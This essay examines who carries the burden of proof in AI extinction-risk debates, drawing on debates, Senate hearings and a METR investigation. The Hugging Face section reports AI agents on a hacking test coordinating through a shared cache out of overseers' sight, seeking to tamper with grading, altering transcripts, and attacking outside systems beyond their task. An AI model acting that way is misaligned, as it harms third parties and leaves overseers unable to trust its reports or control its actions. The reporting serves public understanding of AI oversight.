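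Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, scientists who don't profit from faster development could help set the standards, and readers could tell which evaluators were any good. In legal terms, Cotra thinks developers haven't yet met their burden of production, so it is too early to ask whether they have met their burden of persuasion. Advocates face a similar problem. If nobody has a settled way to measure whether a system would try to escape human control, a confident prediction that it will is also hard to check.

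Some of the evidence can't be published because it would reveal trade secrets. Cotra points out that when METR investigated OpenAI's agents that summer, it published its methods but withheld its prompts and code. She believes a careful reader of the report can still interpret the evidence about as well as she can.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

That report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the most detailed public evidence so far of AI agents escaping their developer's control. In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that would prove it had succeeded. The test's designers had accidentally included some impossible tasks, in which the flaw couldn't be exploited.

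OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal repository, and some noticed traces of the others there. They began leaving messages by creating folders in the repository's cache. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They avoided using this method because they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. METR understands that OpenAI had never set up this check, so the agents could have submitted the flags without being disqualified. Instead, one agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others looked for ways to replace the target software, alter their own transcripts or tamper with the grading.

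On 11 July, these projects led the agents to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack, and METR describes agents joining even though they recognised that it was outside their task. At least one refused, calling another agent's actions malicious in reasoning that appears in a LessWrong post of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. METR also found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

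OpenAI confirms in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face. The company adds that the agents also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure, and that it had reduced their safeguards to test their full hacking ability.

These findings satisfy some of the skeptics' demands. The agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which is the kind of actual harm Thierer asked for evidence of. They also pursued a goal for days, which Andreessen thought AI couldn't do, and tried to hide what they were doing. The break-in did the same harm whether or not the agents "really" wanted anything.

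The findings don't show that AI will try to kill anyone. The agents were trying to pass a test. A skeptic can describe the incident as a security failure, in which a company gave impossible tasks to hacking agents with weakened safeguards and connected them through a shared repository. This is true, and a company can fix each mistake. An advocate can reply that an AI doesn't need to hate people to do enormous damage, and that a goal as minor as passing a test was enough to cause this incident.

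How much the incident should change someone's mind depends on what they expected. Anyone who thought AI agents couldn't cooperate, conceal their actions or leave their assigned task was wrong. But a skeptic who expects developers to learn from accidents and someone who expects extinction would both have predicted accidents, so the incident gives little reason to prefer one view to the other.

It is more informative about safety cases. METR found that the agents reached milestones together that they couldn't have reached alone, so a developer that tested one agent at a time would have underestimated them. The last step in Clymer and colleagues' method, on how the parts interact, is therefore especially important. The falsified transcripts are also a problem because developers would cite such records as evidence of safety. Skeptics who rely on several independent checkpoints should be concerned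 too, since agents that share what they learn can help one another get past the same safeguard.

METR's evidence also has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts but had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its wording, but it stands by its findings.

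One reader of the LessWrong post objected to OpenAI's terms and wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack, and a court may be able to order the kind of discovery that METR had to negotiate.

METR wants deeper investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If a few faulty tasks caused the misbehaviour, the skeptics' account becomes much stronger, but a cause in how companies train all their agents would support MIRI's claim that current methods don't reliably produce the goals developers intend.

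Without waiting for those answers, Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and says it might be the last one. If she is right, skeptics who want a more serious demonstration before they act may not get one in time. But the claim that no further warning will come is a forecast, and it also needs support.

### Coxon, Hubinger and two replies

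In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years working on the early stages of model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both are "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent, but said the company was trying its best.

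How much Coxon's and Hubinger's testimony should count depends on their knowledge and motives. Both know how frontier companies work. Neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate, since Coxon gave up his job and Hubinger's estimate could embarrass his employer, so their sincerity is easier to believe. But a sincere estimate can still be wrong, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to all such estimates applies to Hubinger's. Coxon's charge of irresponsibility is easier to investigate, because outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its commitments.

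Franzen (2026) replied in VentureBeat with *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. He accepts part of the warning and supports international cooperation on AI safety, but he sees the danger as people using AI to oppress and kill each other. He believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value its existence, and that if one did turn hostile, people could fight back with equally powerful AI systems on their side.

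Under the claimant rule, Franzen has to support the claim that intelligence brings concern for humans. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence against it, because many agents understood that they were exceeding their task and carried on. If he answered that they weren't intelligent enough to count, then no misbehaviour by present systems could count against his view, and he would be asking advocates for evidence that only a superintelligence could provide. His point about defensive AI is easier to test, since researchers can set agents to attack a network and see whether other agents can protect it.

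Matthew Petti's reply, *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe*, appeared in the libertarian magazine Reason on 22 September. He attributes the warnings to an "almost religious belief" that superintelligence will soon replace humanity, which he says many AI researchers share with the people who fear them. He thinks this belief assumes that AI will outdo people at every kind of task, rather than stay brilliant at some and poor at others, and that AI that improves itself will cause an uncontrollable explosion of intelligence. He thinks it also assumes that something smarter than humans could remain fixed on a destructive goal, and that being smarter would be enough to defeat them.

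Those are fair questions, and Petti didn't raise the standard of proof by asking them, since critics had been asking much the same for years. His explanation of why insiders believe in the danger is less useful, because a belief can spread like a religion and still be true. It is, however, a reason not to count each worried researcher as a separate witness. If a hundred people hold a view because they absorbed the same assumptions, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgements.

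Petti also argues that restricting AI would leave it in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly and deprive the public of tools to defend itself. This could be true even if Hubinger's estimate were right.

### Predictions that failed

Advocates have made predictions that turned out wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. He has since admitted that he was wrong about the profession, and *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) uses the admission against AI "doomerism". The error is a good reason to distrust Hinton's dates and job forecasts, but it bears less directly on extinction, which depends on whether people can control a superintelligence.

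The AI Futures Project has graded its own forecast, *AI 2027*, a scenario that described the arrival of superintelligence in detail and gave figures readers could check. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the pace they predicted. They raised that estimate to about 75 percent in July after more data came in. They conceded that their forecast had been too fast. They had placed the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. At the 65 percent rate, it would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, and they expected some further slowing.

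Most other forecasters erred in the opposite direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed that figure by July. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but they reached 94 percent by September.

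Todd's comparison weakens any skeptical argument that assumes slow change, since the revenue figures suggest that customers are adopting AI quickly. It also makes it harder to rely on the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who thought extinction much less likely than the AI experts did, because superforecasters can no longer point to a good record on AI. That doesn't show that their estimate of extinction risk was too low, since forecasting how fast a technology improves is different from forecasting what it will do to people.

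Some skeptics have also made poor predictions. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the programmer danluu checked the forecasts of Zitron, a critic of the AI industry's finances. Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, but its revenue rose from $165 billion that year to $201 billion in 2025. Zitron was writing about business, so his errors count against skeptics who expect AI to fail, not those who expect it to succeed safely.

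Rapid progress can raise the overall risk of catastrophe by making superintelligence more likely to arrive soon, but by itself it isn't evidence that superintelligence would be fatal. People who expect AI to cure diseases predict rapid progress as confidently as people who expect AI to kill everyone. Suppose someone sees a 20 percent chance of superintelligence by 2035 and a 5 percent chance that it would be fatal, which makes a 1 percent chance of extinction from a superintelligence built by then. If fast progress raises the first figure to 60 percent, the total rises to 3 percent, but the 5 percent stays the same. To raise that figure, an advocate needs evidence about how such systems would behave or how well people could control them. A shorter time to prepare might be part of that evidence, if the advocate could show that safety research was falling behind.

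The advocates' concessions are also about speed and jobs, which are easy to check. Nobody can check the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone until someone builds one, so advocates are unlikely ever to have to concede it. Amodei's September warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet was easier to test, because he gave a date. A year without such a takeover wouldn't quite refute him, since he said only that it could happen. Researchers could get closer to an answer by building a sealed copy of part of the internet and measuring how much of it a swarm can seize.

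## How has the burden shifted in recorded debates?

Debaters can't wait for experiments like that one, so they argue from the evidence they have and spend much of their time telling the audience which side has too little. On 22 June 2023, four AI researchers debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* describes the event as sold out. Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion. Their opponents were Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute.

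### Four interviews before the Munk Debate

The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four beforehand, and The Hub, a Canadian news site, published the interviews. LeCun told him that making AI safe was an ordinary engineering problem, and that asking how to do it before anyone had invented human-level AI was "like asking for turbojets to be safe in 1930". If that is right, nobody can be expected to demonstrate safety yet. But LeCun also predicted that the engineering would succeed. He had a design in mind and admitted that nobody had built it or knew whether it worked, but concluded, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." Under the claimant rule, he would have to support that prediction.

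LeCun also conceded that language models like ChatGPT are "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so if scaling them up led to human-level intelligence. He didn't believe scaling would achieve that, and bet that such models would disappear within five years. That deadline is the middle of 2028, but companies still build their leading systems on language models, so his reassurance doesn't cover the systems people use.

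Mitchell questioned the evidence, a New York Times report that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites, and lied to the worker about why. She found that a person had suggested hiring someone and had done all the typing. "We know that these systems have no agency of their own," she told Griffiths. Her correction was fair, but her broader claim has aged badly, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face three years later without being told to.

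Tegmark made his usual comparison with new medicines and added that many people expected superhuman intelligence within two years, or even one. Those dates have passed too. Bengio was more careful about timing, saying that researchers might find the missing ingredients in a few years or might need decades. He asked, "can we take a chance?" That question puts the burden on anyone who wants to go ahead, however long the research takes.

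### On stage in Toronto

Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automated summary of the recording, lists the arguments in order. In his opening statement, Bengio said he had looked for a convincing reason not to worry and hadn't found one. Mitchell spoke next and demanded a convincing reason to worry. She called the danger unfounded speculation, compared calls to restrict AI with calls to halt vaccines over imagined risks, and said any assessment of the threat should rest on scientific evidence.

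Tegmark began the rebuttals by noting that 67 percent of the audience had already voted that AI was an existential threat, and he asked for extraordinary evidence that it wasn't. This turned Sagan's rule against the skeptics by treating theirs as the extraordinary claim. But the vote showed only what the audience found surprising, and Tegmark would hardly have accepted a heavier burden if the figures had been reversed.

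LeCun replied that nobody could disprove the doomsday scenarios but that the risk was negligible. The speakers then discussed the philosopher Bertrand Russell's example of a teapot orbiting the Sun, too small for any telescope to find. Russell used it to argue that people who believe in such a thing can't expect doubters to disprove it. Bengio agreed that there was no evidence for the teapot but said there was clear evidence that AI was becoming more intelligent. That is a good answer to the charge that advocates have no evidence, but it supports only one step of their argument. LeCun already accepted that step, since he expected human-level AI too, but he doubted that people would lose control of it.

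Later, the supporters of the motion proposed reversing the rule for powerful AI, so that developers would have to prove safety before deployment instead of others having to prove danger. The opponents had already agreed that companies should test a technology before deploying it, and thought companies were doing so. Both sides therefore expected companies to produce some evidence, but they hadn't settled who would judge it or what would happen if the judge remained unconvinced.

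### What "poses" requires

Griffiths had told Mitchell in her interview that an existential risk was deliberately "a high bar". On stage he read out Bostrom's definition of the term, which established how bad the outcome had to be. The motion was only that AI "poses" a threat, so nobody specified how probable that outcome had to be.

In his closing statement, Tegmark told the audience that they could vote for the motion without being certain, because any chance above zero was enough. Hardly anyone could vote against a motion that weak, including LeCun. According to von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, LeCun put the risk at about that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark gave as 1 in 100 million. Mitchell refused to give a figure, but she had told Griffiths that she couldn't possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years, which suggests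 she couldn't rule the risk out either.

The opponents were denying a stronger claim, that a catastrophe was probable enough to worry about in the foreseeable future. Neither side's reading matches ordinary use, in which a threat is a danger probable enough to justify some precaution. Few people would call a 1 in 100 million chance a threat, but most would call the gun in Walton's example one, even though it had only a one in twenty chance of being loaded. How probable the danger must be depends on the stakes and the precaution, and the motion mentioned neither. A motion such as "There is at least a 1 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100" would have given both sides the same claim to debate, although they would then have had to defend a number.

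An earlier Munk motion required the advocate to prove more. In 2021 Mitchell debated Stuart Russell on whether trying to build true AI was "one of the great existential risks of our time", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). Russell had to show that AI was among the greatest dangers and that the danger belonged to the present era. Much of what Mitchell said in Toronto in 2023 would have directly answered the 2021 motion. But her claim that superhuman AI wouldn't arrive in the foreseeable future was irrelevant to the 2023 motion, which had no time limit. Bengio and Tegmark also argued about dates, though, which made their case seem to depend on superhuman AI arriving soon.

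The debaters also used "threat" in different senses, without settling whether to count the precautions people will take. If engineers maintain a town's levees, it can be true both that the river threatens the town and that the town won't flood. LeCun expected engineers to make AI safe, so he saw no existential threat. Bengio and Tegmark thought people had to recognise the threat before anyone would do the engineering. Bengio pointed out that anyone who proposes a solution has admitted there is a problem. He and LeCun could have agreed that uncontrolled superhuman AI would be dangerous and then argued about their real disagreement, whether LeCun's design would control it.

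All four speakers and Griffiths kept moving from the size of the danger to what governments should do about it. These are separate questions, since a listener could believe that AI might kill everyone and still oppose the moratorium Tegmark had called for that spring. Mitchell raised a third when she argued, as Richards and colleagues did in Noema, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Her version of the argument assumed that the danger was negligible, which she still had to show.

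Even a sympathetic observer could lose track of which claim a piece of evidence supported. In a table comparing the four speakers, von Wendt first listed Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10 to 50 percent. Bengio wrote in to explain that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

### A swing of three points

Before the speeches, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it. When Griffiths asked whether they might change their minds, 92 percent said yes. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so he asked for a show of hands, called the result a draw for the time being and promised to email ballots.

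Accounts of the result differ. Von Wendt saw figures of 61 to 39 at the end of the video. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the official result as a win for the opponents by a 3-point swing. One of von Wendt's readers copied totals of 64 to 36 from that page when the organisers updated it. The update also listed a 4 percent gain for the opponents, a discrepancy the reader attributed to rounding.

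On any of these counts, most of the audience still agreed with Bengio and Tegmark. They lost because Munk Debates scores each side by how much support it gains, as *The Great Debate* did on Canadian television. This method overcorrects for a friendly audience. Let *p* be the share of the audience that supports the motion at the start, and suppose that the same fraction *r* of each camp changes sides. Then

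change in support = (1 − *p*)*r* − *pr* = *r*(1 − 2*p*)

The result is negative whenever *p* is above one half. In Toronto *p* was 0.67. If 9 percent of each camp had switched, about 6 people in every 100 would have left the supporters and 3 would have joined them, taking support from 67 percent to 64. That matches the official result, as one would expect if both teams had been equally persuasive. To increase their support, Bengio and Tegmark had to convert their opponents' supporters at more than twice the rate at which they lost their own, since 0.67 divided by 0.33 is about 2.

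The calculation also shows why a headline about the debate was misleading. Munk Debates (2023) announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but 3 percent is the net shift. In the example above, 9 percent changed their opinions and most of the changes cancelled out. The organisers would have had to compare each person's two votes to find out how many people changed their opinions.

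Even the net shift may not reflect any change of opinion. Von Wendt points out that the number of people who replied to the email is unknown. If 500 people had voted each time, and both groups had been random samples of a much larger audience, a gap of at least 3 points would appear about a third of the time even if nobody had changed their mind. People who answer an email may also differ from people who vote in their seats.

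Swing scoring therefore gave Bengio and Tegmark a heavier burden of persuasion than the wording of the motion did. The word "poses" let them argue for a possibility, but the scoring required them to win over people who had already heard of that possibility and rejected it. LeCun and Mitchell only had to raise doubts among a much larger group. A side that started with 90 percent support would have had an even harder time, since to break even it would need to convert opponents at nine times the rate at which it lost supporters.

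Commentators disagreed about who had deserved to win. Von Wendt, who calls himself heavily biased, thought Bengio and Tegmark had far stronger arguments but their opponents' were more familiar. He also suggested that Mitchell's flat denial may have made LeCun look moderate. One of his readers complained that Tegmark had simply reversed the burden of proof, but reported moving towards Bengio. Chartable's podcast *Munk Debate on AI commentary* sided with Mitchell, on the grounds that Bengio relied more on speculation about future technology than on evidence from existing systems. One evening's vote can't settle that disagreement, and controlled studies of persuasion are a better guide to what changes people's minds.

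### Tegmark recasts a ban

In November 2025, Tegmark and Dean Ball debated whether to ban superintelligence on the terms set out in the Statement on Superintelligence. Ball is a former White House adviser who helped write America's AI Action Plan. Liron Shapira hosted the debate on his podcast, Doom Debates, and his *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* includes a transcript.

That wording made Tegmark the claimant, and he immediately tried to shift the burden by saying that anyone who rejects the Statement must think companies should be allowed to build superintelligence with no consensus that they can control it. Ball answered that a law would have to define superintelligence, and that any definition was likely to forbid things people want. He described a system that has solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, speeds up AI research, and reasons about law and writes code better than any human.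 He expected such a system by about 2030 and didn't think it would pose the kind of danger Tegmark feared. Ball also said that researchers can't learn whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. He thought a ban would leave that work to a single licensed group, which would be dangerous in its own way.

Tegmark replied that the law didn't have to mention superintelligence at all. A government could list the harms it won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and leave the rest to the developer. "It's the company's obligation to demonstrate that they meet the standards," he said. Ball said that this was a licensing regime and no longer a ban, and Tegmark more or less agreed.

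The change helped Tegmark a good deal, because he no longer had to define superintelligence or show that it would be catastrophic. Each company would instead have to make the case for its own system. But he was still proposing a new law, so he had to argue for it. He had also dropped half of the Statement, since a company that met the safety standards could go ahead without strong public support. In closing, Ball remarked that Tegmark hadn't spent much time defending the Statement itself.

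Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, which he said had left more than 100,000 American babies without arms or legs. Ball didn't correct him, but the drug actually harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide and very few in the United States, where Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve it because the maker hadn't given her adequate evidence of safety. The true story would have supported Tegmark's argument better, because putting the burden of proof on the manufacturer prevented a disaster.

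### "Prove a negative"

Ball next objected that regulators of this kind don't generally require companies to "prove a negative". The Federal Aviation Administration doesn't ask a manufacturer to prove that its plane will never crash. It asks for positive statements about parts of the plane, for example that the turbine blades have a certain chemistry and meet a certain technical standard.

Ball's description of aviation is accurate, but the manufacturer still bears the burden of proof. A company that can't show that its turbines meet the standard isn't allowed to sell the plane. The approach Ball described makes the burden easier to meet by replacing a claim that is impossible to prove with many smaller ones, and developers who write safety cases do the same. Tegmark agreed with nearly all of what Ball said, and added that the law can set an overall target and let companies decide how to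 reach it. He gave the example of nuclear power, where he said a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is less than one in 10,000 years before it may start building.

Ball then argued that a turbine has one job but a general-purpose AI system can do almost anything, so it is hard to say which positive statements would establish that it is safe. He also doubted that a regulator would consider only extinction risk. Politicians would want it to consider job losses too, and industries that AI threatened could use it to block their competitors. Tegmark's answer, that the government need only name the harms, solves the first problem if the list is short, but not the second, because a legislature could always add to the list.

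An hour later, Ball used the same phrase to defend himself. Shapira had asked both men for their P(doom), slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, and Ball had put his at about 0.01 percent. When Tegmark pressed him on the risk, Ball answered, "I can't prove a negative. That's why you can't say it's zero." He was right, but companies could give the same excuse for not proving that their systems are safe. If Ball may believe without proof that the risk is very low, advocates should accept less than proof from developers who hold the same belief, and Ball should expect those developers to offer more than confidence.

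### One mistake too many

Ball's own default was to regulate after the fact. He thought people should be free to release new technology unless they behave recklessly or with gross negligence, and that courts should make them pay for any harm. Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball conceded that liability doesn't help in that case. Liability also fails in less extreme cases. If a model helped someone start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, the victims could bankrupt OpenAI and still not recover most of their losses. Ball didn't dispute that such dangers are a classic reason for policy beyond liability.

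Even so, he wanted standards to grow out of experience. In his account, people build and use a technology, some of them are harmed, courts decide who is responsible, and officials eventually turn the lessons into rules. He thought standards officials invent without experience tend to be burdensome and unrealistic. He expected rules for general AI models to develop this way over about a decade.

Tegmark accepted that learning from mistakes had worked for cars, which came before seatbelts and traffic lights, and for fire, which came before fire codes. But he argued that technology keeps getting more powerful, and that at some point "one mistake was one too many". He thought hydrogen bombs had already passed that point, which is why nobody is allowed to buy one and promise to pay for any damage. He thought superintelligence would be past it too. He was happy to keep learning from mistakes with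 driverless cars or AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

This argument refutes Ball's method for any technology past the threshold. It doesn't show that superintelligence is past it, which is what Ball doubted. He said he hadn't seen persuasive evidence of how extinction would happen. The comparison with hydrogen bombs hides this difficulty, because the United States had tested nuclear weapons and dropped two on cities before governments agreed on how to control them, so everyone knew what one mistake could do. An advocate who relies on this argument still has to convince listeners that superintelligence could be just as destructive, although Ball's preferred way of finding out would give the answer too late.

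### A "high burden of proof"

Half an hour after that exchange, Ball said, "I think there's a high burden of proof," and applied this to every top-down regulatory system, though he didn't claim that none had ever met it. His evidence was the FDA, which he thought needed profound reform. Its trials measure a drug's average effect across a large population, because officials once assumed that a disease was much the same in everyone who had it. Scientists now know that one person's cancer can differ greatly from another's, but companies and officials have built an industry around the old trials and resist changing them. Ball feared that a regulator for AI would also lock in early assumptions.

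A person can accept both Tegmark's and Ball's demands, though they seem opposed. Advocates may have to justify creating a regulator, and once it exists, companies may have to justify releasing their products. Medicine works like this. Tegmark had told Griffiths in 2023 that policymakers created the FDA after scandals in which drug companies killed a lot of people. Those scandals were the evidence for creating the regulator, which then required evidence from the companies. Tegmark and Ball differed over whether the evidence for creating a regulator has to include a disaster. Ball's rule leaves this open, since he never said how an advocate could meet a high burden before one happened.

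By the end, Tegmark and Ball were closer than the debate's title suggests. Tegmark said he would be very happy to start with one light requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the American government. He also admitted that the Statement was deliberately vague, because its purpose was to create the political will for experts to work out the details. Ball said that AI shouldn't stay unregulated forever and that, depending on the specifics, he would be open to requiring certain guarantees from AI companies about tests of their models. He also supported making companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences, a policy he had worked on in government.

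### A host with a side

Shapira is an advocate himself. He describes his show's mission as raising "mainstream awareness of imminent extinction from AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI). He mostly let the two men question each other and gave Ball the last closing statement. But when Ball put the risk at 0.01 percent, Shapira misquoted it as 0.1 percent, ten times too high, and made the same mistake in his recap after the guests had finished.

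The two estimates also described different events. Ball's, for which he gave no calculation, was the probability that AI systems would take control of the world and kill large numbers of people. Tegmark said it was "definitely over 90%" that people would lose control if superintelligence arrived with nothing like the FDA in place. He cited a paper he had written with students at MIT, in which a popular method of controlling superintelligence failed 92 percent of the time in their most optimistic scenario. That result covers only one method, so to derive a probability of catastrophe from it, he would also have to show that other methods are no better and that developers would go ahead regardless.

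Shapira concluded that the gap between the estimates explained the whole disagreement about policy, but an example of Ball's suggests that it explains only part. Ball wouldn't support a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new frontier model was likely to take over the world, but he wouldn't worry about the results, because he expected all nine justices to vote no. He worried more about a panel of union representatives and other interested parties deciding whether a model might be bad for the economy. Tegmark fully agreed that this could go wrong. A person who thought extinction quite likely could share Ball's worry.

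In *Will AI actually destroy humanity*, from another event, Shapira used a format that shifts the burden before anyone has made an argument. He announced that "Godlike ASI is coming soon" (artificial superintelligence) and invited people to change his view. Under the claimant rule he should have gone first, but his first challenger, Igor, opened with reasons why superintelligence is not coming soon.

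### An anti-debate

In April 2026, Ball debated Daniel Kokotajlo under more balanced rules. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would handle human-level AI responsibly, and later co-wrote *AI 2027*. The question was whether it was time for the government "to step in and regulate", or whether AI was "better left in the hands of the market and tech CEOs" (Boeree, 2026, *Anti-Debate*). They first debated this in the usual way. Then each had to present the strongest version of the other's view and attack his own arguments, and together they had to look for a solution.

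When a question has two options, both speakers must defend a proposal, and neither can merely doubt the other's. The options fit Ball poorly, however, because he had told Tegmark that courts should hold companies responsible, which is different from leaving everything to chief executives. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". He also thought some form of superintelligence very likely within 20 years, so his default doesn't come from doubting that AI will become powerful.

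The later rounds gave each man the burden of producing arguments against his own position. Ball had to explain why waiting for harm might be disastrous, rather than leave that to Kokotajlo and then complain that the explanation was weak. Kokotajlo had to explain what could go wrong with regulation. This should make it harder to win by pointing out what the other side has failed to prove. A debater can still choose weak objections to his own case, so it helps to have somebody else write them, as OpenAI does when a reviewer from another team writes a dissent from a safety case. The rules also provide no default if the debaters find no solution. Boeree calls the format experimental and asked viewers how to improve it.

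Ball and Kokotajlo could find common ground more easily because they had already appeared together in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. Transparency is a natural area of agreement for them because a disclosure rule creates a burden of production without specifying how safe a system has to be.

### Recurring moves

Several ways of shifting the burden came up in both Toronto and the debate between Tegmark and Ball:

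- **Citing a majority.** Tegmark used the opening vote in Toronto to call his opponents' view extraordinary, and he told Ball that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. Public opinion matters if the question is whether companies have permission to take a risk. It is weak evidence about how large the risk is.
- **Choosing the precedent.** LeCun compared AI with jet engines, and Ball compared it with computers and the internet, all of which people improved while using them. Ball added that people have always used iron to make better iron, and nothing ran out of control. Tegmark answered that humans had always been part of that loop, and compared AI that improves itself with a nuclear chain reaction. An audience that accepts one of these comparisons has usually accepted a default along with it.
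- **Promising to stop.** LeCun said that if people can't make AI safe, "we're just not going to build it." Ball doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark's reply was that the makers of thalidomide wouldn't have released it either if they had known what it did. The promise is worth something only if developers can recognise the danger in time.
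- **Asking for the plan.** In Toronto, Tegmark asked how his opponents would prevent rogue AI, malicious use, and a future in which machines outcompete people at everything. He later invited anyone with a better idea for controlling superintelligence to publish it. This is a fair request to make of LeCun, who expected human-level AI and claimed to have a solution. Mitchell could answer it only by first accepting that such AI was coming, which she denied.
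- **Retreating to a smaller claim.** Tegmark finished in Toronto by asking the audience to accept only that the risk was above zero, and he offered Ball a single light requirement in place of a ban. Ball started by opposing a ban and ended up open to some mandatory guarantees. A smaller claim is easier to prove, but a listener who accepts it hasn't yet been given a reason to accept the larger one.

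## How do hearings and laws assign the burden?

Nobody has to act on the result of a debate, but companies have to obey laws and court rulings. Legislators usually hold hearings before they pass a law, and a senator's question can determine which side has to defend itself.

### Two hearings in 2023

On 16 May 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Senator John Kennedy asked them to assume that many members of Congress didn't understand AI, that this might not stop Congress from regulating it badly, and that part of the AI community might kill everyone, on purpose or by accident. He then asked for "two or three reforms, regulations, if any" that they would adopt. Because Kennedy had asked them to assume the danger, the witnesses didn't have to prove it and only had to say what would help.

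Altman proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke those licences. Marcus wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any widespread release. Under either plan, the developer would carry the burden of persuasion. Montgomery preferred rules for particular uses of AI. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her on whether Congress should create an agency, she said she didn't think so, and he made her explain why, so that day the burden fell on the person who doubted the need for a regulator.

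Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to Congress to "plead with us to regulate them". But Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, thought companies tend to capture the agencies that regulate them, and suggested letting people sue AI developers instead.

Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July. Amodei asked for mandatory testing and auditing of powerful new models before release. He admitted that the science of testing was in its infancy, so nobody yet knew what a company would have to do to pass, and he wanted the government to fund research on measurement. Russell wanted regulators to recall any system that broke certain rules, for instance by helping terrorists build biological weapons. He told the senators that the difficulty of preventing such violations did not excuse developers.

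All three July witnesses favoured strong safeguards, and nobody was there to argue that the danger was unproven, so their agreement is weak evidence that safety advocates had met their burden of proof. In September, Hawley and the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, published a framework that called for an independent body to license developers, but Congress didn't enact it.

### "Just yes or no"

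Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee, alongside executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave. The committee announced in *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) that the hearing would examine "how removing regulatory barriers on the AI supply chain can accelerate innovation". Describing regulations as barriers implies that anyone who wants to keep one has to justify it.

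The chairman, Ted Cruz, asked the witnesses how harmful it would be to the race for AI if America required prior approval, as he said Europe did. By asking how harmful it would be, he assumed it would do some harm. Altman said it would be disastrous, though he had proposed a licensing agency himself two years earlier. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, noted the shift in his position. Kennedy had asked what would help if the danger was real, while Cruz asked what harm a precaution would do. A senator deciding whether to require approval needs answers to both questions, and Altman could have answered both as he did without changing his mind about the technology.

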